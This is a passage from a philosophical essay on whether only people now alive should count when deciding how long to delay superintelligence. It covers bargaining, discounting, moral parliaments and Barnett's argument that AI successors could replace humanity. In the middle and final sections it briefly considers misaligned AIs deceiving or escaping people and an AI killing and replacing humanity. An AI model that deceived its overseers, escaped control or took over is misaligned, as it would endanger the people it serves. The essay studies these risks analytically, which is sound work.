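But Rawls's test protects future people less than it seems to. Anyone making the choice knows that she exists in some generation. She therefore has a strong reason to stop earlier generations from leaving her a ruined world or a permanent tyranny, but much less reason to forbid a gamble that, if lost, would only have prevented her from being born. Rawls could have had everyone who might ever live take part in the choice, but he thought such a gathering would stretch the imagination too far.

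A defender of the coalition can also reject the test. The young woman really didn't know how much she would earn, but nobody has ever been unsure whether they themselves would be conceived. The commenter asked only whether people would have signed the code at some point in their own past, and at any such point they already existed.

A serious problem with this reply is that, if only real uncertainty counts, healthy adults have no reason of this kind to agree to support a man with a severe disability from birth. They know they were not born with his disability, and he was never in a position to sign as someone who might turn out healthy.

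### Living people with nothing to offer

People now alive probably can't all help, harm or bargain with one another. A refugee with no money has nothing an AI company needs and no way to stop it. Parents can bargain for a newborn, and many adults will support disabled people because they might become disabled themselves. But some people have lifelong disabilities and no relatives to speak for them.

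The coalition must therefore either leave out some living people or include them for a reason other than their bargaining power. The obvious reason is that their lives can go badly, which will be just as true of someone born in 2090.

Without appealing to power again, it is hard to see how the coalition could count the refugee and leave out the girl.

Someone who wants to include all the living could instead adopt contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. The refugee could reasonably reject a principle that lets a company risk her life, even though she has nothing to offer the company. A girl born in 2090 under a tyranny that people alive today had carelessly allowed could reasonably reject a principle that permitted their carelessness. But people who never exist cannot reject anything, so contractualism may still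 give the living no duty to ensure that future generations exist.

Advanced AI could leave almost everyone with as little bargaining power as a refugee. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accuses some AI developers of trying to make human labour worthless as fast as possible. One critic in the discussion below the post adds that people would lose their bargaining power along with their work. Another thinks weapons matter more. He argues that the powerful began to treat ordinary people fairly well when firearms made mass armies valuable, and that they will stop if AI weapons make those armies useless.

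Barnett replies in the same discussion that automation will create enough wealth to support everyone, through welfare, charity, families, investments and the few jobs that people prefer humans to do. He may be right about the wealth, but welfare and charity depend on politics and goodwill. Under a strict contractarian view, people who control the machines would owe nothing to those who can no longer help or harm them.

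People alive now have a reason for caution that doesn't depend on future generations. Most of them can negotiate good terms only while somebody still needs their cooperation, so they should settle who will control superintelligence and who will share its benefits before anyone launches it.

### Admitting AIs to the coalition

Barnett's challenge about AIs is strong for contractarians, because an AI that can help or harm people meets their condition for membership, while an unborn child doesn't. His proposal to give some AIs legal freedoms works like a bargain. AIs whose goals differ from ours would have less reason to deceive us or escape, and both sides could gain from trade. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) adds a moral case and questions the assumption that our main goal should be to prevent humans from losing power.

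However, such a bargain is stable only while both sides need it. If AIs became far more powerful than people, we would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures. The commenter who argued with Barnett expected advanced technology to prevent wars, because each side could prove its strength and both could then agree to the settlement a war would have produced. That would save lives, but the weaker side would still get only what it could have won by fighting.

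Another reader thought that welcoming a peaceful handover to AIs amounted to "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over", and asked whether he could therefore have all of Barnett's possessions.

A coalition could keep AIs out by appealing to loyalty instead of power. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues that nobody needs a justification for putting humans above other entities. But if loyalty needs no justification, people who favour the living over later generations don't need one either. Barnett similarly says that once we give up impartiality, it makes little sense to favour the species over the present generation, or even over oneself.

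His last example suggests a problem for the coalition. If we may narrow our loyalty from the species to people now alive, we may also narrow it to our own country, family or self. Most people feel special loyalty to their families, but far fewer feel it towards 8 billion strangers just because they are alive at the same time.

Utilitarians could include AIs for a different reason. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that AIs might create a great deal of moral value even if humans were gone. That depends on whether AIs have moral standing, which we cannot infer from their bargaining power.

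### Overlapping generations

Gauthier left the unborn out of the bargain, but he did not think this gave the living permission to ruin the future. Generations overlap, so each person cooperates with both older and younger people. A baby born today will be 64 in 2090 and may need nurses who have not yet been conceived. Those nurses will in turn need younger people. Gauthier thought this chain of cooperation linked the living to people in the distant future.

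People now alive have a selfish reason to leave the next generation a decent world, since poor or resentful young people might not support them in old age. This reason is weaker for harms that take a long time to appear. If a waste dump will start to leak in 300 years, nobody it harms will ever meet the people who built it. The victims' only protection is that each generation in between might want to leave its own successors a safer world.

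Extinction is an even harder case, because it would leave no younger generation to withhold its help. People now alive have a strong reason to avoid being killed, but the chain of generations adds little to that reason.

Superintelligence might also end older people's dependence on younger ones, which holds the chain of generations together. If machines do all the nursing and farming, today's baby will need nothing from people born later. During a long pause, the living would still need younger workers. Overlapping generations therefore protect future people best if superintelligence comes late, and may do little for them once it has arrived.

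### The tyranny of the contemporary

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses the phrase "tyranny of the contemporary" in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), a book about climate change. The phrase describes how each generation can take benefits for itself and pass the burdens to later generations, which cannot stop it.

Suppose every generation can gain 1 unit by polluting, but doing so makes the next generation lose 2. If they all pollute, the first gains 1 and each later generation is 1 unit worse off than if nobody had polluted. Every generation except the first would therefore prefer a rule against polluting. But by the time a generation is in charge, its predecessors' pollution has already harmed it, and it still gains 1 by polluting. The first generation gains nothing from the rule, so no generation has a self-interested reason to start following it.

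This problem is harder to solve than that of the two companies, which could both gain from a deal, because later generations cannot offer the first one anything in return for restraint. If the contractarian argument is correct, each generation acts within its rights, but almost all of them are worse off.

A defender of the coalition could reply that calling this tyranny assumes that future people have a claim on us, which Gardiner needs to prove. But if they have no claim, poisoning the water supply of 2300 wrongs nobody as long as no living person minds, and few people would accept that. Gardiner's objection is weaker when applied to extinction, because a generation that dies out leaves no later one to bear the harm. It applies fully to a superintelligence that lets the living prosper but leaves their descendants under a dictator.

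Governments often promise to treat future people well. Alemanno reports that 81 of 196 national constitutions mention future generations, and that about 32 of those impose a duty. He also thinks that present generations have mostly failed to keep such promises, and he wants institutions that can hold them to account. The constitutions show that living people often want to protect future generations when they write rules for themselves, but their record of keeping these promises suggests that it would be unwise to rely on that wish alone.

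### Bargaining over a launch date

Even if only the living count, they still have to agree on when to launch. Suppose Ruth is 75 and has a 3% chance of dying each year, while Idris is 20 and has a 0.1% chance. Superintelligence will give them both very long lives if it goes well and kill them both if it doesn't. The risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. To keep the example simple, their death rates never change, and each cares only about the chance of being alive after a successful launch. (The numbers are illustrative.)

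That chance is the probability of surviving the wait multiplied by the probability that the launch goes well. For a launch in five years, Ruth's chance is 86% × 88%, or about 76%.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Ruth's chance | Idris's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| In 5 years | 12% | 76% | 88% |
| In 10 years | 7% | 69% | 92% |
| In 20 years | 2% | 53% | 96% |
| In 30 years | 1% | 40% | 96% |

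Ruth wants to launch superintelligence today, and Idris wants to wait about 29 years. Their deal depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose nobody may launch without a deal, so without one, neither gets superintelligence. Gauthier's rule is to make the largest concession as small as possible, measuring each concession as a share of the most that person could have gained. Here that means launching in a little over six years. Ruth's chance is then 74% instead of 80%, and Idris's is 89% instead of 96%, so each gives up about 7% of their best possible chance.

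Suppose a company will launch tomorrow unless Ruth and Idris both agree to stop it. Each has an 80% chance without a deal. Any delay makes Ruth worse off, so she refuses. A five-year wait would raise Idris's chance by almost 8 percentage points and lower hers by about 4, but a self-interested bargainer has no reason to care that his gain is larger than her loss.

Idris might be able to buy Ruth's agreement. If young people paid for medical care that halved her death rate, a five-year wait would give her an 82% chance and both of them would gain. The company's launch might also be more dangerous than a careful one. If the company's launch carried a 30% risk, both of them would prefer a wait of up to nine years to no deal.

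Other ways of deciding give other launch dates. Half of all people are younger than about 30, and with the same falling risk most of them would do best to wait well over ten years, so a majority vote could lead to a long delay. Averaging everyone's chances gives a wait of about nine years, as in the corrected version of Bostrom's model. A coalition of the living that gives no weight to future people could thus launch at once or wait more than a decade, depending on how it decides.

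Disagreements about the facts can divide the coalition further. If Barnett is right that a violent takeover by AI is unlikely and that a pause would do little to prevent one, people now alive should hurry to develop AI. But they should stop if Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are right that rushing to build superintelligence would kill everyone, as they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

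### Asking what all living people want

A coalition of the living would also have to decide what a superintelligence should do. *Aligned to whom?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests basing its goals on the "coherent extrapolated volition" of all living humans. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes they share and look for common principles where they disagree.

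The page presents the living as the obvious default that people who disagree about much else could settle on, not as the ideal group. A proposal to count only Americans would offend everybody else, and a proposal to count future people would start an argument about which ones. Future people would still have some influence, because the AI would consider whatever living humans care about, or would care about if they knew more.

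This is a better reason for starting with the living than the contractarian one, because it doesn't imply that anyone else is unimportant and it applies to the refugee with no bargaining power. Starting with the living could also discourage a race to build AI. If the American and Chinese governments each expected the winner to impose its own values, both would have a reason to hurry. They would have less reason if either country's AI would serve the same 8 billion people.

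The proposal also has difficulties. People who knew more might want very different things from what they want today, and nobody could easily check whether an AI had worked this out correctly. A child born the day after the AI recorded everyone's wishes would have a say only through other people. How well future generations were protected would depend on how much the living turned out to care about them.

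*Aligned to whom?* treats arguments over how to use a superintelligence as a distraction for now. Nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goals, so the page recommends an international ban on developing superintelligence, and warns that these arguments make it look like a prize. Countries that disagree about religion or justice can still agree that they don't want to be destroyed.

### An alliance against extinction

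People who care mainly about the living and people who care mainly about the far future could work together without settling their disagreement, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk* (2022). If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, people have an ordinary reason to prevent it and need no theory about the distant future.

In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, one participant similarly argued that preventing extinction will attract more allies than longtermists' other plans for improving the far future. MacAskill agreed, and expected people to devote far more effort to preventing extinction as the dangers became clearer. But he thought almost nobody cares how later civilisations will use resources outside the solar system.

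David Moss, another participant, was less sure that the popularity of a general aim carries over to particular policies. He said that promoting democracy might appeal to people more than reducing risks from AI, even if preventing extinction sounds better than improving the far future, though his early research did not suggest that it did.

MacAskill has also called agreement between the two groups fragile, because it could break down as the evidence changes or as more money becomes available. In the symposium he noted that the best course may require sacrifices from people alive today, who may then oppose it. One example is a delay that harms them more than it helps them. The two groups could agree to wait while each year of delay made AI much safer, then split once safety progress slowed and longtermists still wanted to wait.

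The two groups could also split if longtermists favored more risk. MacAskill imagines a large population living extremely well, but only within the solar system, for about five billion years. He compares this with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a similar society 20 times the size. The gamble doubles the expected amount of well-being, so a strict follower of the total view should take it. People now alive would face a 90% chance of death to create a larger population that wouldn't benefit them. MacAskill finds the gamble hard to defend, so not every longtermist would take it.

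The allies would also have to define extinction. The symposium defined it as the end of intelligent life originating on Earth, so a world where conscious AIs had killed and replaced every human would not count as extinction. People who joined the alliance to stay alive would want a different definition.

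## Giving future people some weight, but less

People who agree about preventing extinction may still disagree about a long delay. One possible compromise is to give each future life a tenth or a thousandth of the weight of a present one. This may not change the answer, because nobody knows to within a factor of trillions how many future people there could be.

Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, from a low starting level. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during the delay, while the lower risk would save 80 million of the living in expectation. Under the break-even rule, the delay therefore causes a net loss of about 540 million lives among people alive now. Preventing extinction also saves future people, and counting them makes the delay worthwhile if 1% of N, multiplied by the weight w, exceeds 540 million.

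| Future people if humanity survives | Weight above which the delay is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | Even full weight is not enough |
| 40 billion | Even full weight is not enough |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 19 |
| 100 trillion | 1 in 1,900 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 19 million |
| 10²³ | 1 in 1.9 trillion |

With 10²³ future people, the delay is worthwhile if each future life gets more than about 5 ten-trillionths of the weight of a present one. A weight of one millionth is a steep discount but still far above that threshold. With only 10 billion future people, the delay is a mistake even if their lives count equally with present ones.

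Giving each future person less weight therefore does little to settle these decisions, unless few people will live in the future or something limits their total weight. Philosophers and economists have proposed several possible limits.

### Discounting later lives

Economists usually give later benefits less weight, and many use a formula from Frank Ramsey's work in 1928:

discount rate = δ + ηg

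Here g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how quickly extra goods lose their value as people get richer. If our descendants are richer than we are, another £100 will do them less good, so even someone who cares about them as much as about us can discount future money. This doesn't justify discounting their lives, so the term that matters for extinction is δ, the rate at which we discount well-being itself.

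Economists have used δ, the yearly rate at which future well-being is discounted, to represent two different things. As Mogensen (2019) explains in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, William Nordhaus set it at 1.5% in his work on climate change. His rate reflects pure time preference, which means caring less about well-being simply because it comes later. Nicholas Stern thought pure time preference indefensible and set δ at 0.1%, his figure for the yearly risk that humanity dies out.

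Stern's 0.1% is a forecast of how many future people there will be, not a judgment about how much they matter, so it belongs in N rather than w in the break-even rule. Applying it to an N already reduced for later disasters, as Thorstad's is, would count those disasters twice.

This difference determines whether the delay in the ten-year case is worthwhile. Suppose 125 million people are born each year for as long as humanity lasts. With a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, we should expect about 125 billion future births, which is enough to make the delay worthwhile. Now suppose humanity lasts forever, but we discount each birth by 1.5% for each year until it happens. All those births together then count as much as about 8.3 billion present lives, which is not enough to make the delay worthwhile. At this discount rate, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.4 percentage points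 to be worthwhile, compared with 0.8 if only the living count.

Pure time preference thus limits how much future people count in total, at least if the birth rate stays level. If people settled other planets and births grew by more than 1.5% a year, the discounted total would keep rising until the growth slowed. For the ten-year delay, any discount rate above about 0.23% a year is enough to favour the living.

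The best argument for such a rate is that without one, people seem obliged to sacrifice too much. Mogensen cites a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which a generation with no time preference ought to save at least two-thirds of its income for its successors. Arrow found this an unacceptable strain. But if the problem is excessive sacrifice, it would be better to limit the sacrifice directly. A discount rate also weakens duties that we could fulfil with very little sacrifice, because it makes deaths in the distant future hardly count.

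The deeper objection is that when people live seems irrelevant to how much they matter. Mogensen quotes the philosopher Simon Caney, who points out that living later does not make anyone less deserving or her needs less pressing. Ordinary impatience can't justify discounting between generations either, because the earlier and later benefits go to different people. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) defends impatience within a single life, using the example of a sports fan who would rather see her team win in 2022 than in 2030. Her preference may be irrational, but so is caring about the team at all, and anyone who wants to satisfy people's preferences has to count it.

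### Loyalty to nearer generations

Mogensen thinks Caney's argument proves too little. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have lower moral status. In the same way, we might care more about nearer generations because of how they are related to us, without believing later people are worth less.

For Mogensen, the relevant relationship is kinship, which weakens with each generation, from our children to our grandchildren and beyond. He suggests that kinship could give all the people now alive shared reasons to favour the next generation when they act together, as well as giving each family a reason to favour its own descendants. In his example, two mothers can work together to save exactly two of three drowning people: one child of each mother, and a stranger to them both. Neither mother's own ties give her a reason to prefer saving both children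 to saving her own child and the stranger, but together the mothers clearly have most reason to save both children. Mogensen mentions risks from AI as one of the problems that call for people to act together in this way.

Parfit had objected that kinship could never justify a standard discount rate, because we should not give our own descendants less weight than strangers. Mogensen agrees that descendants should count for at least as much as strangers. Humanity as a whole has no living strangers, so he asks how we would treat human beings we discovered on another planet. Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would be like valuing one of us above 1,710 of them, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. He thinks it plausible that the weight on future people should never fall below 1/500, before any separate discount for the chance that humanity dies out first.

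A weight of 1/500 protects the living only if there are fairly few future people. The ten-year delay becomes worthwhile once there could be more than 27 trillion of them, and even Greaves and MacAskill's "restricted" estimate is 100 trillion. Mogensen admits that this kind of partiality does not rule out very great sacrifices, and he suggests that we may have to accept them.

His argument gives even less support to a coalition of everyone now alive. He considers whether sharing a moment in history could create a bond, as fighting in the same war does for soldiers. Unlike later generations, we have all lived through the Great Recession and Brexit. He thinks any loyalty based on this must be very weak. Kinship is a much stronger bond, but it extends to people not yet born. A grandmother has more reason to care about a grandchild born in 2045 than about a living stranger on another continent.

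Mogensen also thinks we are allowed, but not required, to favour ourselves over our descendants. If a woman gave up her own treatment for her grandchildren's sake, nobody would say she had acted wrongly. This is less helpful to a government considering a long delay, because most of the people who would die waiting have not volunteered.

Partiality towards people alive now can sometimes favour delay. MacAskill (2025) says in *Better Futures* that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival over work to make a surviving civilisation better. A catastrophe would kill people alive now, so these obligations favour a delay that lowers the risk quickly, but they count against waiting in the ten-year case.

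A long pause may also be abandoned partway through, because the people of 2036 will have different children and loyalties from the people of 2026 and may weigh the same future differently. Broome regards such a foreseeable reversal as irrational. Mogensen replies that generations are made up of different people, and that two people who disagree are not being inconsistent. He seems right, but a government that wants a pause to last ten years still has to expect that its successors will reconsider it.

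### Limits on adding up small claims

Another way to limit future people's claim on us is to stop adding people's interests together. Contractualists ask whether any individual could reasonably reject a principle, and in T. M. Scanlon's version, people can't combine their complaints. If we can either save one person from death or spare a hundred people a headache, we compare the death with each headache in turn, and we save the one person because death is worse than any single headache.

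*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) applies this to AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research that would halve a country's one-in-a-million risk of a fatal catastrophe. The country has 100 million people, so the research would save 50 lives in expectation. But it would give each citizen only a one-in-two-million chance of being saved, while the operation would almost certainly save each patient. If claims can't be added up, Arthur has to save the patients.

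Curran argues that Arthur can't answer the patients by pointing to 50 people he would otherwise save, because there is no outcome in which 50 people die. The catastrophe will either kill 100 million people or not happen, and Arthur can be almost certain that his research will save no one. If each citizen faced a separate risk, as with an ordinary disease, he could expect real people to survive because of him, and the argument for research would be much stronger.

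Some philosophers allow claims to add up as long as none is trivial compared with the claim on the other side. To decide which claims are trivial, Curran asks what a person would be obliged to give up for someone else. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road. Crossing carries a tiny risk of being hit by a car, but he would be wrong to put that risk ahead of her life. Curran concludes from this that even millions of such small risks can't add up to outweigh a death.

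This would justify rejecting Bostrom's advice to wait a year for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk. But a one-percentage-point reduction is 20,000 times as large as the one Arthur could buy. Most people would probably say Harry may refuse to run a 1% risk of death to save a stranger. If so, one-point reductions may be large enough to add up across people, in which case the number who benefit matters again.

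People who never come to exist are a separate problem, because it's unclear that they have any claims to add up. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. On her account, the size of the future makes no difference to whether a delay is justified.

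Someone who agrees with Parfit that existing can benefit a person might answer that possible people have a claim to be born. But that claim would be extremely weak, because any given possible person has almost no chance of existing, even if humanity survives. Whether a particular child is conceived depends on countless accidents.

Claims about the quality of life are easier to defend. Curran sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that the number of future people is fixed. On those assumptions, if a delay lowers the chance of a permanent AI-backed tyranny by one percentage point, everyone born later has a claim to that one-point better chance of a free life. If claims that small may be added together, preventing the tyranny could justify a long delay.

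Refusing to add up people's claims also seems to forbid sensible precautions. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano above a city of 10 million people, with a 0.05% chance of an eruption that would kill them all. An engineering project would make them safe, but the same money could save Donald, a patient in another city. The project would save 5,000 people in expectation, and governments routinely pay for such projects. Yet each resident gains only a 1-in-2,000 chance of being saved, so a contractualist who refuses to add up their claims has to treat Donald instead.

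Curran says this is hard to accept and offers a partial reply. A government that protects many cities from many disasters can be nearly certain of saving somebody eventually, so it can justify the whole programme to Donald. But under strict contractualism, this reply doesn't justify a programme with only a 70% chance of saving lives, which also seems worth having. It also lets a government justify a useless project by attaching it to a good programme. And it helps little with superintelligence, which people may launch only once.

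The strict version, which compares only one person's claim with one other's, has a stranger result with AI. Suppose a one-year delay would lower the risk that AI kills everyone from 10% to 5%. The delay would save about 400 million living people in expectation, but about 60 million people who would otherwise have lived would die during it. A man who will certainly die this year without new medicine has a 90% chance of surviving if the launch is today and none if it is postponed. Waiting improves nobody's chance by more than five percentage points, so his claim is the strongest and the launch goes ahead, against the interests of nearly everyone alive. That is a good reason to allow some adding up of claims across people, even if there are limits on it.

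### Value that levels off

The total weight of future people would also have a limit if each additional life added less value than the one before. It would then matter a great deal whether the future contained 10 billion people or nobody, but hardly at all whether it contained 100 trillion or 200 trillion. This view is about the value of whole populations and doesn't imply that the later people enjoy their lives any less.

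A simple formula shows how this could work. Let C be the most that all future lives together can be worth, measured in present lives, and let the value of N future people be

C × N/(N + C)

When N is small, each future life counts for nearly as much as a present one. As N grows, the total approaches C but never passes it. If C is 20 billion, for example, a future of 10 billion people is worth about 6.7 billion present lives, and a future of 1 trillion is worth 19.6 billion. A future of 10²³ is worth just under 20 billion, so the huge population estimates that make a small weight per person useless have almost no effect here.

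The advice about delay now depends on the cap. With a cap of 20 billion and a large future, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.2 points. The ten-year delay, which lowers the risk by one point, is still not worthwhile, because it would save the equivalent of only 280 million lives. With a cap of 100 billion, it would save the equivalent of more than a billion lives and easily be worthwhile. The ten-year delay becomes worthwhile at a cap of about 54 billion, and there's no obvious way to tell whether the cap should be higher or lower than that.

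A cap also gives a sensible answer to MacAskill's choice between a guaranteed large, happy civilisation and a 10% chance of one 20 times the size. Both civilisations would be close to the cap, so the larger one would be worth barely more, and a 10% chance of it would be worth only about a tenth as much as the guaranteed one. Someone with this view can be very cautious about extinction without caring much about filling the galaxy.

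But suffering causes a serious problem. If the cap applies to miserable lives as well as happy ones, another billion tortured people make hardly any difference once the future contains enough misery, which seems plainly wrong. If the cap applies only to happy lives, a large future can be worse than no future at all, as it can under the procreation asymmetry. With a cap of 20 billion, even 100 trillion happy lives could not make up for 100 billion miserable ones.

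It's also unclear whose lives should count towards the cap. More than 100 billion people have probably lived already. If we count them, we may be so close to the cap that saving the future is worth very little. The case for delaying AI would also become weaker if archaeologists found that ancient populations were larger than we thought. Parfit made a similar objection to the view that we should maximise average well-being. He argued that research on ancient Egypt shouldn't affect whether a couple should have a child. We could avoid this problem by counting only future people, but then each generation would start counting from zero and value the same future differently.

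### When we are unsure which view is right

Each of these limits has problems, and a reasonable person may be unsure which view to accept. MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* that nobody should be certain of a view on which better outcomes don't matter. He also argues that we should take moral uncertainty into account when we act, which leaves the question of how to do so.

One method is to maximise expected moral value. We estimate how good an action is on each moral view, multiply each estimate by our confidence in that view, and add up the results. People often deal with ordinary uncertainty, such as whether a medicine will work, in the same way.

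Suppose Hannah is 99% confident that only the living count and 1% confident in the total view, and that there could be 10²³ future people. If only the living count, the ten-year delay she is considering loses 540 million lives. On the total view, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk saves 10²¹ lives, which comes to 10¹⁹ when weighted by her 1% confidence. The expected gain is nearly 20 billion times the expected loss, so Hannah has to support the delay, although she is almost sure that it's wrong.

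She would have to support it even if her confidence in the total view were one in a trillion. The calculation treats her confidence the way the break-even rule treats the weight w, so the same threshold of about 5 in 10 trillion applies. Modest doubts about the total view therefore don't prevent the size of the future from determining her decision. This is another case of fanaticism, based on a tiny chance that a moral theory is true rather than a tiny chance of a huge prize.

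The method also assumes that a life is worth the same amount on both views, which isn't obvious. We could instead give each view the same scale, so that the best option on that view scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If the only options are to delay or not, not delaying would then score 0.99 and delaying 0.01. But this overcorrects, since it treats a choice where trillions of lives are at stake on one view just like a choice where almost nothing is at stake on that view.

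### A moral parliament

Bostrom thought his analysis of what is best for people alive now might be one party in a moral parliament, which is meant to let the stakes matter without deciding everything. The parliament is an imagined assembly where each moral view has seats in proportion to our confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and we do what they decide.

Suppose 60 delegates count only the living and 40 hold the total view. They have to choose how long to wait before launching a superintelligence. The risk is 10% today, and safety research makes quick progress at first and slow progress later. (The numbers are illustrative.)

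| Wait | Risk at launch | Expected deaths among the living |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 800 million |
| 2 years | 7% | 675 million |
| 3 years | 6.4% | 686 million |
| 5 years | 5.5% | 733 million |
| 10 years | 4% | 915 million |

Delegates for the living want to wait two years, while delegates for the total view want to wait ten because they care far more about the risk than about anything else. If the majority could impose its choice, it would have no reason to bargain. So suppose that when the delegates can't agree, a lottery decides, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the seats.

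A lottery with a 60% chance of a two-year wait and a 40% chance of a ten-year wait would result in about 771 million expected deaths among the living and an average risk of 5.8%. Both sides do better by agreeing on five years, which lowers expected deaths to 733 million and the risk to 5.5%. Maximising expected moral value would lead to a ten-year wait, even if the total view had only one seat in a hundred.

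A view's seats in the parliament depend on how plausible it is, not on how many lives it puts at stake. If the possible future shrank from 10²³ people to 100 trillion, the total view's delegates would still want ten years and would have the same power to get it. A parliament therefore avoids the problem that rules out simply giving each future person a smaller weight.

However, the result depends heavily on what happens if the delegates fail to agree, just as it did for Ruth and Idris. If a company would launch immediately without a deal, the total view's delegates would want any delay they could get, and the others could offer only two years. We choose a lottery as the fallback to give minorities some power, but the idea of a moral parliament doesn't imply that a lottery is the right one.

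The outcome also depends on what else the parliament decides. A real government also makes decisions about hospitals, pensions and foreign aid. Delegates for the total view would see little at stake in these compared with extinction, so they might give up their votes on all of them in return for ten years of delay. The other side would demand a lot in exchange, since moving from five years to ten would mean about 180 million more deaths among people alive now. But if the total view's delegates could offer enough, they would still control when AI is launched, even though the parliament would stop them from controlling everything else.

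A more basic complaint is that bargaining seems an odd way to find out what's right, since no delegate thinks five years is the best answer. Defenders can reply that someone who is unsure often does well to hedge, as an investor may buy a mix of shares even though she knows it won't turn out to be the best choice. Still, it's hard to explain why a person's duties should depend on a deal between imaginary politicians, or on how good those politicians are at making threats.

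Hannah may also be unsure whether to use a parliament or to maximise expected moral value. If she settles that question by maximising expected value, the enormous number of possible future people will again dominate the calculation. To avoid this, she has to adopt the parliament without treating it as one more uncertain theory, and she may not have a good reason to do so.

Finally, somebody has to decide how many seats each moral theory gets, and people rarely know how confident they are in a theory. But mistakes in the allocation do limited damage. If the total view had 10 seats instead of 40, both sides would prefer a three-year wait to the lottery.

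## Whether AI successors would count as future people

In the moral parliament, delegates for the total view wanted the longest delay because they assumed that extinction would leave no future people. That assumption would hold if an asteroid destroyed all complex life, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might build a civilisation of its own. If members of that civilisation counted as future people, these delegates would have far less reason to delay AI, and perhaps none.

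### The replacement argument

Barnett calls extinction by AI a catastrophe of replacement, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Losing humanity's future is an astronomical loss only if nothing of similar value takes its place.
2. An AI capable of killing everyone would probably outlast us, build a civilisation and spread through space.
3. That civilisation could be about as valuable as ours would have been.
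4. So the main loss would be the 8 billion people it killed, not the 10²³ or more who might have lived later.
5. An AI that powerful could also cure diseases and reverse ageing.
6. So we should decide how long to wait by comparing the risk to people alive now with the benefits to them.

Barnett still thinks that killing 8 billion people would be terrible. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. The break-even rule gives the same answers if only people alive now count.

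His second argument is about the motives of people who want to delay AI. He directs it at effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, many of whom defend delay on what look like utilitarian grounds:

1. The usual case for delay is that preventing an existential catastrophe matters far more than getting the benefits of AI sooner.
2. Utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally, whatever their species.
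3. A world run by AIs could contain as much well-being as one run by humans.
4. So utilitarians who want a delay need some reason to expect less well-being in the AI world.
5. They rarely give one.
6. So the usual case seems to depend on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could consistently argue for delay, for example by claiming that AIs won't be conscious or will suffer terribly, but he complains that he has seldom seen anyone do so. However, people often leave out premises they think are obvious. Many advocates of delay probably assume that an AI that murdered humanity would create little of value afterward. That assumption may be wrong, but it isn't necessarily a prejudice about species.

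### Replies on the Effective Altruism Forum

One critic objected that Barnett had made a very strong claim, that an AI civilisation could be as valuable as ours, and had then asked everyone else to disprove it. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours, so we should suspend judgment until we know more.

Another critic said that AIs probably won't care about what humans care about, so their world will be worse by our standards. Barnett asked whose standards those were, since people disagree. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. This comparison weakens the argument less than he thinks, because North Americans, like people everywhere else, fear pain, love their children and enjoy friendship, and an AI might do none of these things.

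Barnett also compares replacement by AI with the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone now alive will die and people with different values will take over. The same critic replied that parents and children share a culture as well as genes, and that we have obligations to the next generation which we can't hand over to machines. He thought we had far fewer obligations to people in the distant future. His reply therefore supports some loyalty to our grandchildren, but gives little support to the idea that losing trillions of distant descendants would be astronomically bad.

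Barnett imagines two futures to show that most people don't care much about the species. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the Earth. In the other, everyone alive has two brutal years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is surely right. But the first future also gives the living 98 more years and a much better life, so the choice shows only that people don't value the species above everything else. In a better test, everyone would get the same 100 good years and choose whether to leave the Earth to aliens or to other humans.

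### How closely the two futures would have to match

Suppose that a civilisation of AIs would be worth some fraction q of the human future it replaced. If q is 0, extinction destroys the whole future. If q is 1, the AIs make up for everything except the deaths of the living. Counting future people equally, the loss from extinction is then P + (1 − q)N. The table applies the break-even rule to a future of 100 trillion people, assuming that the risk is low to begin with. (The calculation is illustrative and isn't Barnett's.)

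| Value of the AI future compared with ours | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Worthless | 0.00006 points |
| Half as good | 0.0001 points |
| 99% as good | 0.006 points |
| 99.99% as good | 0.3 points |
| Exactly as good | 0.8 points |
| 100.01% as good | None, because replacement is an improvement |

Barnett's conclusion that the loss would fall mainly on the living therefore holds only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value. One reader of his essay made this objection and estimated that the two values would have to be within one part in a billion of each other. If the AI future were 1% worse, the difference would equal a trillion lives, or 125 times the number of people alive now.

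Barnett could answer that the possibilities cancel out because we don't know whether the AI future would be better or worse than ours, but they cancel only if they balance almost perfectly. Suppose the AI future will be either worthless or twice as good as ours. If the chance that it is worthless is 50.1% instead of 50%, the expected loss is 200 billion lives. If the chance is 49.9%, the total view would favour human extinction.

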